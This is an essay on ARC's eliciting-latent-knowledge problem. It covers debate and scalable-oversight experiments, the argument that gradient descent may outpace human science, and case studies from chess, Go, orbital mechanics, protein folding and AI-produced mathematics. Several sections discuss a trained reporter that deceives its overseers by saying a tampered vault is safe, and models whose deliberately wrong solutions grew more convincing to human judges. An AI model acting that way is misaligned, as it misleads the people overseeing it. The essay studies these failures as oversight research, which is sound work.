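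The computation can also become large. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 8 to the power *q* for *q* subclaims per round, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. An honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With *ρ* at 4 and a tree of depth five, it is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. The estimator needs errors smaller than that to tell honest provers from dishonest ones. The bound on its work grows with the square of the precision, which multiplies it by about another 17 million. These are upper limits from a proof, and trained networks might need much less computation, but they suggest that the method suits shallow debates with a few robust subclaims per round.

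For eliciting latent knowledge, the requirement that the prover can answer every subclaim may matter more than stability. The predictor may have latent knowledge that the diamond is gone but be unable to answer the questions, each small enough for a human to judge, that would prove it. The protocol makes it much harder to win by hiding an error, but it doesn't supply an argument if none exists.

### Knowledge that comes from too many examples

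Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something by reasoning step by step from other facts and knowing it by learning a pattern from data, as when a doctor recognizes an illness before being able to say why. Debate was designed for step-by-step reasoning. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could support with a written argument that a layperson could check at every step.

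A short debate is poorly suited to the second. Suppose the predictor has learned from a million records that a faint flicker in the footage is a sign of tampering. The records are independent, and each raises the odds in favour of this hypothesis by one part in 100,000. Together they multiply the odds by about 22,000, which is overwhelming evidence. A judge who reads a hundred of them sees the odds rise by a tenth of one percent, which the opponent can fairly call noise.

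The debater could cite a statistic computed from all the records, and the judge could then check the method and a sample of the data. That helps when the pattern is something people can describe, such as flickers per minute. A neural network may instead rely on thousands of small cues that it combines in a way that has no name. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that, for computation in general, a version of an argument that humans can judge may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the version that another AI can judge is short.

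Christiano's essay on universality considers whether studying the training data could give an overseer good reason to trust such patterns. In the easiest case, the model makes deductions from a few rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer can test how well the rules explain past data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the deductions to the same beliefs. The task is harder if the model simulates every atom in a room with Alice and Bob in it, because the overseer also needs a bridging hypothesis, which links facts about atoms to facts about people.

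His hardest example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a large table of numbers according to certain constraints and reads the forecast from one entry. Anyone can check that entry against the market and learn to trust it. The other entries may contain accurate beliefs too, but the program's track record doesn't reveal what they are about. An overseer has to search for an interpretation that makes sense of the constraints as well as the forecasts. In the vault example, the footage corresponds to the entry with a track record, and the diamond's location is somewhere in the rest of the table.

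Christiano hoped that finding the interpretation wouldn't be much harder than finding the program. Of all kinds of reasoning, he worried most about opaque computations that simply work. He thought that none of the practical versions of amplification or debate he listed was likely to be universal without an additional mechanism. A later proposal, imitative generalization, is meant to provide one by having people learn from the data through an added body of knowledge.

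### Correct verdicts in experiments

Experimenters can't yet grade how well an overseer judges a model that knows physics nobody else does. Sandwiching gets around this by using a model whose ability lies between that of the people it helps and that of experts, who can say afterwards who was right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues gave participants difficult exam questions that required subject knowledge they lacked, and questions about long texts that they had little time to read. Participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done without it.

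Two studies of debate then withheld the text from the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people who had read a story debated a question about it in front of judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes, Valentine et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

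These are large gains on a task that suits debate unusually well. The knowledge the judge lacks is in a document, and a debater can often settle a dispute by quoting a sentence from it. There is no such sentence to quote for what a predictor has learned about a flicker from a million records. All three studies count correct answers. To measure understanding instead, an experimenter could remove the debaters and ask the judge a new question about the same story.

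Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), training one model to produce solutions and a smaller model to judge them. The first model had to get the judge to accept correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others. As training went on, people with limited time became better at recognizing the correct solutions but worse at catching the deliberately wrong ones, which had grown more convincing.

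The model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer, but the second model's solutions became harder for people to follow. For the vault's owners, this would mean giving up some of the predictor's skill to get plans they could assess, and ARC wants to keep that kind of loss small. Kirchner and colleagues also measured whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether they learned any mathematics.

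All these tasks have answer keys, but scientific research often doesn't. An assistant that helps people extend their picture of the world has to judge which questions are worth pursuing, usually long before anyone can tell whether it chose well. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this ability in *TASTE* (August 2026), using proposals for AI safety research. Researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

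They estimate that another researcher would choose the preferred proposal in 77% of these pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, did so in 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance, and with so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

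*TASTE* measures agreement with experienced people, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. One commenter on *TASTE* also objected that neither side had tried very hard, since the researchers seemed to have had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

The human side of the experiment comes closer to measuring understanding. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they were strongly confident about. Some of the change came from correcting simple misreadings, and some from arguments about whether a technique would work. People had changed their minds for reasons they could explain to each other, though it is not yet known whether their new judgements were more accurate.

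## Why gradient descent may learn faster than science

Suppose that debate or amplification works as hoped, and the vault's owners have honest assistants that do science and explain what they find. Christiano and colleagues think training could still produce a dishonest reporter, because the predictor may learn things faster than the assistants can discover and teach them. Their counterexample runs as follows:

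1. The owners can spend only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark takes to train.
2. Gradient descent and science change a picture of the world by different kinds of steps.
3. Some knowledge may therefore cost far less to acquire by gradient descent than by science.
4. If so, the budget runs out before people have learned everything the predictor uses. A reporter that reasons as well as it can within the best picture people have reached by then will agree with all their labels.
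5. When a later plan tampers with the sensors by a method outside that picture, this reporter says that the diamond is safe.

The argument depends on the cost of science, so it would no longer be convincing if the owners could pay for as much science as they liked. It doesn't require any knowledge to be permanently beyond people.

### What a small allowance buys

Suppose training the unaligned benchmark takes 100 units of computation, and a system can use at most 110 and still be competitive. The owners need a predictor as good as the benchmark, which takes 100 units, leaving 10 for the assistants' research, the lessons they give people, and the reporter. If teaching people everything the predictor learns takes 500 units, the predictor and the teaching together take 600, well over the limit of 110.

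If every piece of knowledge took the same effort to teach, 10 units of effort would cover 2% of the knowledge. In practice some pieces would be easier, and the assistants would start with the easy ones that seemed relevant. People might learn most of what matters for the vault that way. But the breaker needs only one plausible failure, and can suppose that the physics behind the transistor attack is hard to teach.

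By the same figures, science would have to use far fewer resources than gradient descent. If teaching took 100 units, the same as the predictor, doing both would take 200. The owners could avoid needing both if people who had learned everything made the forecasts themselves, and a fast model then learned to copy them. The table doesn't include the resources needed to train that model.

| Cost of teaching people everything the predictor learns | Total if the owners also train the predictor | Total if well-taught people replace the predictor |
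|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600, too much | 500, too much |
| 100 | 200, too much | 100, affordable |
| 10 | 110, affordable | 10, affordable |

ARC would also like the extra cost to grow more slowly than the benchmark's. Suppose the benchmark grows a hundredfold, to 10,000 units, and the allowance for everything else grows tenfold, to 100. If teaching still costs five times as much as the predictor, it costs 50,000 units, and the allowance covers 0.2% of it instead of 2%. To keep that share from falling, the assistants' cost relative to the predictor would have to fall as both improved. That could happen, since better AI might also be better at research and teaching, but the owners couldn't count on it.

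### Two ways of changing a picture of the world

Each step of gradient descent adjusts all of the model's parameters at once. Nobody has to be able to describe the change, and even the shortest description may be nearly as long as the list of new parameter values.

Science, as ARC uses the word, keeps only the changes people understand. Someone has to think of a new variable or dependency, find evidence for it, and explain it in terms others already understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that these steps don't correspond directly to the updates in gradient descent, so there is no particular reason to expect the two processes to reach the same knowledge with the same effort.

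This doesn't settle which is more efficient, and Christiano and colleagues say that the answer could differ by the kind of knowledge. A student can learn from one textbook sentence what a network might need thousands of examples to learn. If an AI came to think in terms of a deeper physics than ours, they think science would probably be the more efficient way to discover that physics, especially if people kept track of how the new structures produce the familiar ones. The counterexample only requires gradient descent to be much more efficient at learning some knowledge that could help a plan fool the sensors. ARC calls this plausible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

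### What the builder would have to show

The builder could undermine the counterexample with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but Christiano and colleagues don't see how to construct one. Each time the builder asks whether people could learn about some feature of the world by a particular method, the breaker can answer "no," and it isn't clear how the builder would show that those answers are inconsistent.

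With enough time, people could do the arithmetic of gradient descent by hand and arrive at the same parameters as the predictor. They would then make the same forecasts, with no better idea of where the diamond was. The builder has to show that people could understand what the predictor has learned, and could do so within the budget. A general argument would therefore need to show that for any model gradient descent finds, there is an understandable one that predicts about as well, and that finding it requires few extra resources. Machine learning research bears on both claims, although the researchers themselves don't draw the analogy to latent knowledge.

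The encouraging work concerns the Rashomon effect, which takes its name from a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term for cases in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in a class that satisfies

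*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + *θ*,

where *L* is the error on the training data, *f*₀ is the model with the lowest error, and *θ* is a tolerance. The larger this set is, the better the chance that it contains a model with some other useful property, such as being short enough for a person to follow.

Semenova and colleagues fitted decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public data sets. In all 52, as they allowed more complex models, the lowest error fell at first and then levelled off, after which extra complexity mostly added models that fitted badly. They also found that when the Rashomon set was large, most standard algorithms performed about equally well, and some simple models were accurate too. So an owner who sees very different methods perform about equally well on a problem has some reason to look for a simple model.

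*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the Rashomon effect to noise. When outcomes are partly random, the measured error varies more, so the data can't show that one model is clearly better than nearby models. If a simpler class of models can approximate the complex class closely enough, some of those nearby models will be simple.

The vault may not have enough noise for a simple rule to work well. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends on much that no data set records, so a short rule may predict it nearly as well as a long one. But a memory chip could be corrupted only by an exact combination of heat, voltage and timing that no simpler rule comes close to describing.

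The tolerance causes more trouble, because it applies to average error. Suppose the transistor attack occurs in one of every 10,000 training cases. A simple model that is wrong about all of those cases and matches the predictor on the rest loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so it would belong to the Rashomon set at almost any realistic tolerance. If the owners relied on this model to understand the vault, their predictions would be nearly perfect on average, but they would miss the attack. A search for plans that look good to them would tend to find that attack.

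### When a readable answer is harder to find

A simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best sparse model, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules, can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Sometimes no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a model close to the best.

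Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved a sharper result in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988). They separated predicting well from predicting well with a rule of a required form. In the vault example, suppose there are 100 on-off conditions, and the camera's memory fails whenever any one of three combinations occurs, such as "heater 4 is on, fan 2 is off and the door is shut". A readable rule would list the three combinations.

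Pitt and Valiant showed that no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such rules from examples if it must state its answer as three combinations. The proof relies on the standard assumption that no efficient algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

The problem becomes easy if the algorithm may state its answer in a different form. Taking one condition from each of the three combinations and joining them with "or" gives a clause. Whenever the memory fails, one combination holds in full, so every such clause is true. When the memory doesn't fail, each combination contains a false condition, and the clause made from those three is false. The short rule is therefore equivalent to a long list of these clauses, all of which must hold.

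There are at most 200³, or 8 million, such clauses, since each of the 100 conditions can appear as on or off. The algorithm starts with all of them and crosses out any clause that is false in a case where the memory failed. The remaining clauses form a rule that never predicts a failure that doesn't happen and, after enough examples, rarely misses one that does. This rule predicts about as well as the three-line rule, but it may have many thousands of clauses, and few people would accept it as an explanation.

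Pitt and Valiant showed that, for logical formulas, requiring the answer to take a particular form can turn an easy learning problem into a very hard one. They didn't discuss how people do science, but as an analogy, their theorem supports ARC's claim that some knowledge is much harder to acquire in a form people understand.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. People aren't tied to a single form of answer, so they might find another that is readable. Scientists can also run experiments, whereas the learner in the theorem has to take whatever examples arrive. Someone who could operate the vault's heaters and fans would start from one failure, change a single condition at a time, and see which changes made it go away.

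### A world without Newton

Researchers have trained models to predict planetary motion and looked for the science inside them. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), Alex Flint imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions many days ahead. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to predict the planets far into the future, but nobody can read those laws off its millions of weights.

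The people in Flint's world could also train the network to describe in words what is happening. But they don't know the laws themselves, so they could reward a description only for being short and seeming plausible, and a false description can be both. They can get forecasts easily, but they still have to do all the work of understanding them.

One commenter doubted that the network would have found Newton's laws, because people had predicted the positions of stars since ancient times without them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues later ran an experiment very close to Flint's in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

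Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output the strength of this force, then used a program that searches for formulas to find out what law its answers followed. The search found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the other mass. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search returned Newton's law every time.

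Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which positions were near each other, which it did poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Then they varied how many past positions the network was given.

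With only two, they could read the gravitational force from the network's internal values almost exactly, with an *R*² of about 0.999. With 100, the *R*² for the force was about 0.9, but for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse it was about 0.998. This second network had learned the geometry that Johannes Kepler described in the 17th century, before Newton explained it, and it forecast more accurately than the network that had learned the force.

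So in this case the better predictor had not discovered Newton's laws in the way Flint presumed. This supports ARC's claim that gradient descent doesn't retrace the steps of science. It gives little support to the claim that the results are harder to teach, since people understood ellipses before they understood gravity. It may even save the predictor's owners money. If a predictor doesn't use the law of gravity, that law isn't part of its latent knowledge, and the owners don't need to pay anyone to learn it.

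Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test works only if researchers know in advance what to look for. They could test for an ellipse because astronomers had already thought of one.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had earlier recovered Newton's law of gravitation from real data. They trained a network on 30 years of movements by the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They then took the component that computes the interaction between two bodies and searched for a simple formula that matched its outputs. The best match was Newton's law. They hadn't supplied the masses of the bodies, and the method inferred those too.

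Training the network first saved a great deal of computation. If a formula can use *M* different symbols, there are *Mᴸ* strings of length *L*, so ten symbols and a length of 15 give a million billion candidates. Gradient descent can't help with that search, because it works by small adjustments and a symbol can't be changed slightly. Lemos and colleagues say that searching for a formula directly in the observations would have taken orders of magnitude longer than their two-stage method.

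Both players in ARC's game can use this result. The breaker can point out that gradient descent made quick progress where searching directly for a readable formula was impractical. The builder can answer that a readable formula could be found once the network existed, and that the formula was better. It predicted the planets' motion far more accurately than the network it came from, and it should also hold for whole galaxies, where the network would fail.

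But Lemos and colleagues had made the network easy to interpret before training it. They built in Newton's second and third laws, so that one component could only represent a force, and a single number for each body could only represent its mass. The vault's owners can't do the same for concepts they don't yet have. Designing a predictor around concepts people do have may also make it less accurate, as it did for Liu and colleagues, whose most Newtonian network did not make the best predictions.

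### Proteins and hurricanes

Christiano and colleagues illustrate their argument with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. They compare a hypothetical, more powerful future version with a model that can explain step by step why a particular protein folds as it does. They think the second could well cost significantly more to train, but they base this on intuition and give no measurements.

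Later work suggests the comparison is too broad. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Outeiral, Nissley and Deane compared the intermediate steps of AlphaFold 2 and several other programs with laboratory evidence about how proteins fold. The steps contained some information about the folding pathway, but predicted it less accurately than a trivial rule based on features such as the protein's length.

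Roney and Ovchinnikov reached a more favourable conclusion in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022). AlphaFold normally uses the sequences of related proteins as clues to which parts of a protein touch. When Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld those sequences and supplied candidate shapes instead, AlphaFold could still tell accurate candidates from inaccurate ones. They took this as evidence that it had learned an approximate energy function, which measures how stable a shape is.

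The two findings are compatible, because a model could recognize a stable shape without representing how the protein reaches it. If AlphaFold does this, a full explanation of folding would include facts that AlphaFold doesn't use. Its owners could be safe without knowing those facts, but they would need to understand how AlphaFold evaluates stability. Neither study estimates how much effort it would take to teach people this, so ARC's claim about the effort required is still a reasonable guess.

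AlphaFold also depended on several decades of ordinary science, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined in laboratories.

Hurricane forecasting depends on earlier science in a similar way. A Google DeepMind model has predicted storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

Forecasters who know the physics of the atmosphere have thus lost to a network at one of their central tasks. But such networks learn largely from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists produce by correcting a physics-based model with observations. The training data therefore already contains much of what meteorologists know.

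Gradient descent built on existing science in both fields, so neither success shows that it could have replaced that science. ARC's argument doesn't require gradient descent to replace science, because the vault's owners would also start with everything people already know. The argument depends on how much further each process gets with the same additional computation. To measure that, someone would have to give the same data and computing budget to a network and to a group of people with AI assistants, then find out how much of the network's knowledge the people had acquired.

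### Would training pick the wrong reporter?

A penalty on complexity might lead training to favour the direct translator, which answers honestly, even when a bad reporter that reasons within people's understanding of the world also matches every label. The bad reporter has to represent everything people have learned and how it fits together, so each new piece of science makes it more complex. The direct translator only has to map the concepts in a question to the predictor's variables.

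Christiano and colleagues agree that this could work when the predictor is fairly small, but they note that translation can also become more complex. They imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the world in terms of low-level physics. As its physics moves further from ours, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and then fields, the translation may need increasingly complicated functions. The human picture stays the same size, so the direct translator could eventually become the more complex of the two. They concede that the example isn't very realistic and that the progression couldn't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

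The owners might instead refuse any plan that contains a step nobody can explain. This would protect them from this reporter's mistakes, but they built the system because they couldn't design good enough plans themselves. A competitor who accepted unexplained plans would have a more effective vault.

### Needing only one fact

People may need to learn everything the predictor knows, even though their only question is whether the diamond is in the room. An honest yes or no would be enough, but the owners don't have an honest reporter yet. To train one, people have to work out the right answers for the training cases, and those answers may depend on any part of what the predictor has learned.

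The objection does reduce the resources needed for teaching. In the invented budget, suppose only 4% of the predictor's knowledge is relevant to whether the sensors can be trusted. If all knowledge takes the same resources to teach, this part would take 20 units, still twice the allowance. At 2% it would take 10, leaving nothing for the reporter, and at 1% the owners would have enough for both.

People would still have to choose what to study before they knew what the predictor had learned about it. They might skip the chemistry of the wall paint, for example, and miss a way that its fumes could fog a camera lens. Covering most of the dangerous topics would not be enough either. If people learned 49 of the 50 ways to forge the footage, plans that used any of those 49 would get low ratings, and the search would move on to the remaining one, because its footage would still appear to show a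 safe diamond.

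## How well people have kept up with what models find

Nobody has directly compared how fast gradient descent and AI-assisted science acquire the same knowledge, but people have often tried to learn from models that were already ahead of them. These attempts give some idea of what people can learn this way and how long it takes.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It became much stronger than any person, so some of what it knows may be new to people. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract that knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In their preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), they write the target as M − H, the machine's knowledge minus what humans already know.

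They found and selected the concepts in four steps:

1. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and some lines it had considered and rejected, and recorded the network's internal values along each.
2. They looked for a pattern in those values that scored the preferred line above the rejected ones. They favoured patterns that used few of the values, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.
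3. They tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected positions that expressed it strongly, trained a weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the stronger one's moves there, and checked whether the student then chose better moves in new positions expressing the same concept.
4. They kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, since those were more likely to be new to people.

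The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, leaving 24 out of every thousand.

Each grandmaster then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three stages. They solved some unaided, studied others along with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

These results are encouraging, but they come from very few answers. If the stages were equal in size, each had only 12 to 16 puzzles, and a gain of 6 points would be about one more correct answer. The study also had no control group that solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so practice or an easier final set could explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

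If the gains are real, a handful of worked examples taught some of the world's best players something new, with far less effort than years of research would take. But the researchers had first discarded nearly everything a weaker network couldn't learn. Some of the discarded candidates may have been meaningless patterns, and others may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach. The vault's owners couldn't safely ignore the hard ones, because a plan to steal the diamond might depend on one of them.

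The puzzles tested whether the grandmasters could find AlphaZero's move, which a player can do without being able to describe the concept. Finding the move might be enough for labelling, as might a verdict reached through debate. Chess has the advantage that researchers can check each answer against AlphaZero's.

Other work on chess suggests that a strong model's concepts can move away from human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. This makes the network's thinking harder to interpret using existing human concepts. The result doesn't show whether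 people could learn the concepts the deeper layers use, which is what Schut and colleagues tried to find out.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, and within about two years players could study with strong programs on their own computers. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice.

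Professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. *AI makes humans better*, a post on a Go players' forum, reports that an index of their decision quality rose by an average of 0.7 points a year between 2018 and 2021, after falling in some earlier years. It also reports that the share of games with a new strategy rose from 62% in 2016 to 88% in 2018.

The increase in new moves matters because players could raise their scores just by memorizing the openings that programs play most often. Some of the new moves came from the programs. But Shin and colleagues also found players making good moves that nobody had played before, which suggests they had learned something more general than a list of moves.

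This is still a before-and-after comparison, because every professional got access to the same programs at about the same time and no similar group went without them. The judge is also a program, so the index measures how close people's play comes to a machine's standard.

Professional players are highly motivated and can spend all day with a stronger program that will evaluate any position they choose. They improved within a few years, faster than before, but the programs stayed far ahead. If the vault's owners learned from their predictor at a similar pace, their labels would improve, but there would still be many plans that only the predictor understood.

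People can catch up much faster when the discovery is a single idea. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, another superhuman Go program. It learned to win by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the games and used it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. No one had found this weakness through ordinary play, but it was easy to copy once people had seen it. Some ways of tampering with the vault might also rest on a single idea, while others might depend on thousands of small cues.

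### What biologists have read out of trained models

Biologists have sometimes gone further, taking a general rule from a trained model and confirming it in the laboratory. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*. They trained a network to predict from a DNA sequence where certain proteins that control genes would attach to it. Then they examined which parts of the sequence affected its predictions.

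The researchers found that one protein, Nanog, binds more readily to sites spaced at intervals that match the turns of the DNA helix. They also found that one protein's site often helps a second protein bind more than the second's site helps the first. When they edited individual letters of DNA in living cells, binding changed as the network had predicted.

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach to find drugs. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory, trained networks on the results, and used the networks to predict the effects of about 12 million more. For the most promising compounds, they searched for the part of each molecule responsible for the prediction, which pointed to several families of compounds. They tested 283 compounds, and one family worked against drug-resistant bacteria,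 including in infected mice.

In both cases, the network helped people find something they could state and test. Neither study measured how much effort the same discovery would have taken without a network, so they don't show whether gradient descent takes less effort than science. The second study does show that work accumulates at the testing stage. The networks made predictions for 12 million compounds, and the laboratory tested about one in every 43,000.

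Like the researchers who tested networks for ellipses, these teams knew what kind of answer to look for. They only had to find out which binding sites and which parts of a molecule mattered. In a case of ontology mismatch, people might not have such a list of candidates.

### More theorems than anyone can read

In mathematics, the gap between finding a result and understanding it became clear on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

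Each result took about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to subscribers, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At that rate, the 372 results took about 1,100 hours. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, all 4,000 took about 12,000 hours, which many computers working at once could finish in a day. If an expert needs a week to understand one paper properly, reading all 722 would take one expert about 14 years. Many experts could share the work, but some papers are in fields where few people are qualified to read them.

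That comparison leaves out the cost of training the model, and a week per paper is only a guess. But it shows a difference that matters to ARC's argument. Once a model exists, it can produce another result for a few hundred dollars, while understanding that result takes about as much effort as before.

Understanding can also come quickly. The Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, concerns maps that take a list of numbers to another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose such a map is reversible close to every point, so that nearby inputs never give the same output. The conjecture was that it must then be reversible everywhere. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map of three numbers that breaks this rule. As Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*,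 gives it, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

Anyone who can do fractions can check part of the result. The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. To check that it is reversible near every point, we compute its Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere. A map like this is reversible near any point where that determinant isn't zero.

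Someone who has done these calculations knows that the conjecture is false, but may have no idea why such a map exists. Tao says it looks like a massive miracle. The determinant of a map of this kind could have 1,329 terms that vary from place to place, but in this one they all cancel. A polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find the cancellation.

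Other people then found a geometric explanation, and Tao wrote his own version to make the counterexample seem as little like a miracle as possible. He published it on July 21, about a day after the result. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that Alpöge announced the map on July 20 and that people checked it by computer the same day. The counterexample was a short formula on a famous question, and it attracted some of the best mathematicians alive. Even so, Tao's account leaves a few remarkable coincidences unexplained.

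Explanation can also come with the result. In August, four mathematicians used AI to help disprove the HRT conjecture. It held that copies of a function shifted in time and frequency, each multiplied by a number, can't add up to zero unless all the numbers are zero. The mathematicians found a well-behaved function with twelve copies that can. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026), Tao praises them for writing the final argument by hand, with a readable overview and independent numerical checks. Because they had worked to understand the result before publishing it, readers had less to work out themselves.

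### The Yang–Mills committee

In late October, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the mathematical existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. This proof was much longer, and a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, took charge of examining it.

The proof came in a form that a computer can check, so the committee didn't have to verify each step. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. As of their November 3 update, they were comparing the definitions and statements in the computer version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

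The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's proof passed, but also concluded that the proof did not properly credit earlier work.

All this took the committee about a month, and the written version took longer. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported in early November that its 1,147 pages would come after the computer version. When the committee released its remaining material on November 25, it marked each item as unassessed and said it intended to hold meetings to help people understand the work.

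The theorem was therefore secure before many people could have followed its proof. Yang–Mills theory is a human concept that physicists have studied since the 1950s, so the committee could compare the computer's definitions with ones it already knew. If a model proved something important about objects it had invented, people would have no standard definitions to compare with the model's, and they might need a long time to understand even the theorem's statement.

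### Why a proof checker cannot guard a diamond

A proof checker such as Lean, which OpenAI used, requires every step to follow from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems by fixed rules. A small program applies those rules, so nobody has to trust or understand whoever wrote the proof, as they would with an ordinary paper. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, uses problems whose solutions a computer can check, because judging ordinary written proofs is slow and error-prone even for experts.

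People still have to read the statement of the theorem, and how hard this is varies widely. Leech and colleagues describe one of the October results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses a definition already in Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a mistake. Of the October results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that all their formal statements matched the original problems.

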